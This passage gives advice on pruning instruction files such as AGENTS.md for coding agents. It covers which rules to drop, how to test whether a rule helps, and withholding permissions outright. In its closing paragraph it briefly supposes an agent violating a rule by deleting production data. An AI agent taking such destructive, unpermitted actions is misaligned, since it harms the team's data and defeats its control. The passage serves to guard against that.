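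The easiest rules to remove are those that other software already enforces. *Configuration Smells in AGENTS.md Files* (2026) gives the examples of naming styles, import order and maximum line length, which standard tools check automatically. Developers can also remove descriptions that repeat the project's documentation and anything the code now contradicts. They rarely remove instructions without a deliberate effort. *Lessons Outlive Their Failures* cites a survey of 1,867 projects in which instruction files grew by 226% on average over their lifetime, and developers were less likely to delete older instructions.

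A rule that needs judgment, such as when to ask before changing a public interface, should stay in the instruction file if agents make mistakes without it. A team can test this by running a few typical tasks with and without the rule. If even one violation would be unacceptable, as with deleting production data, the team should withhold the permission, because neither a written rule nor a check afterward is enough.
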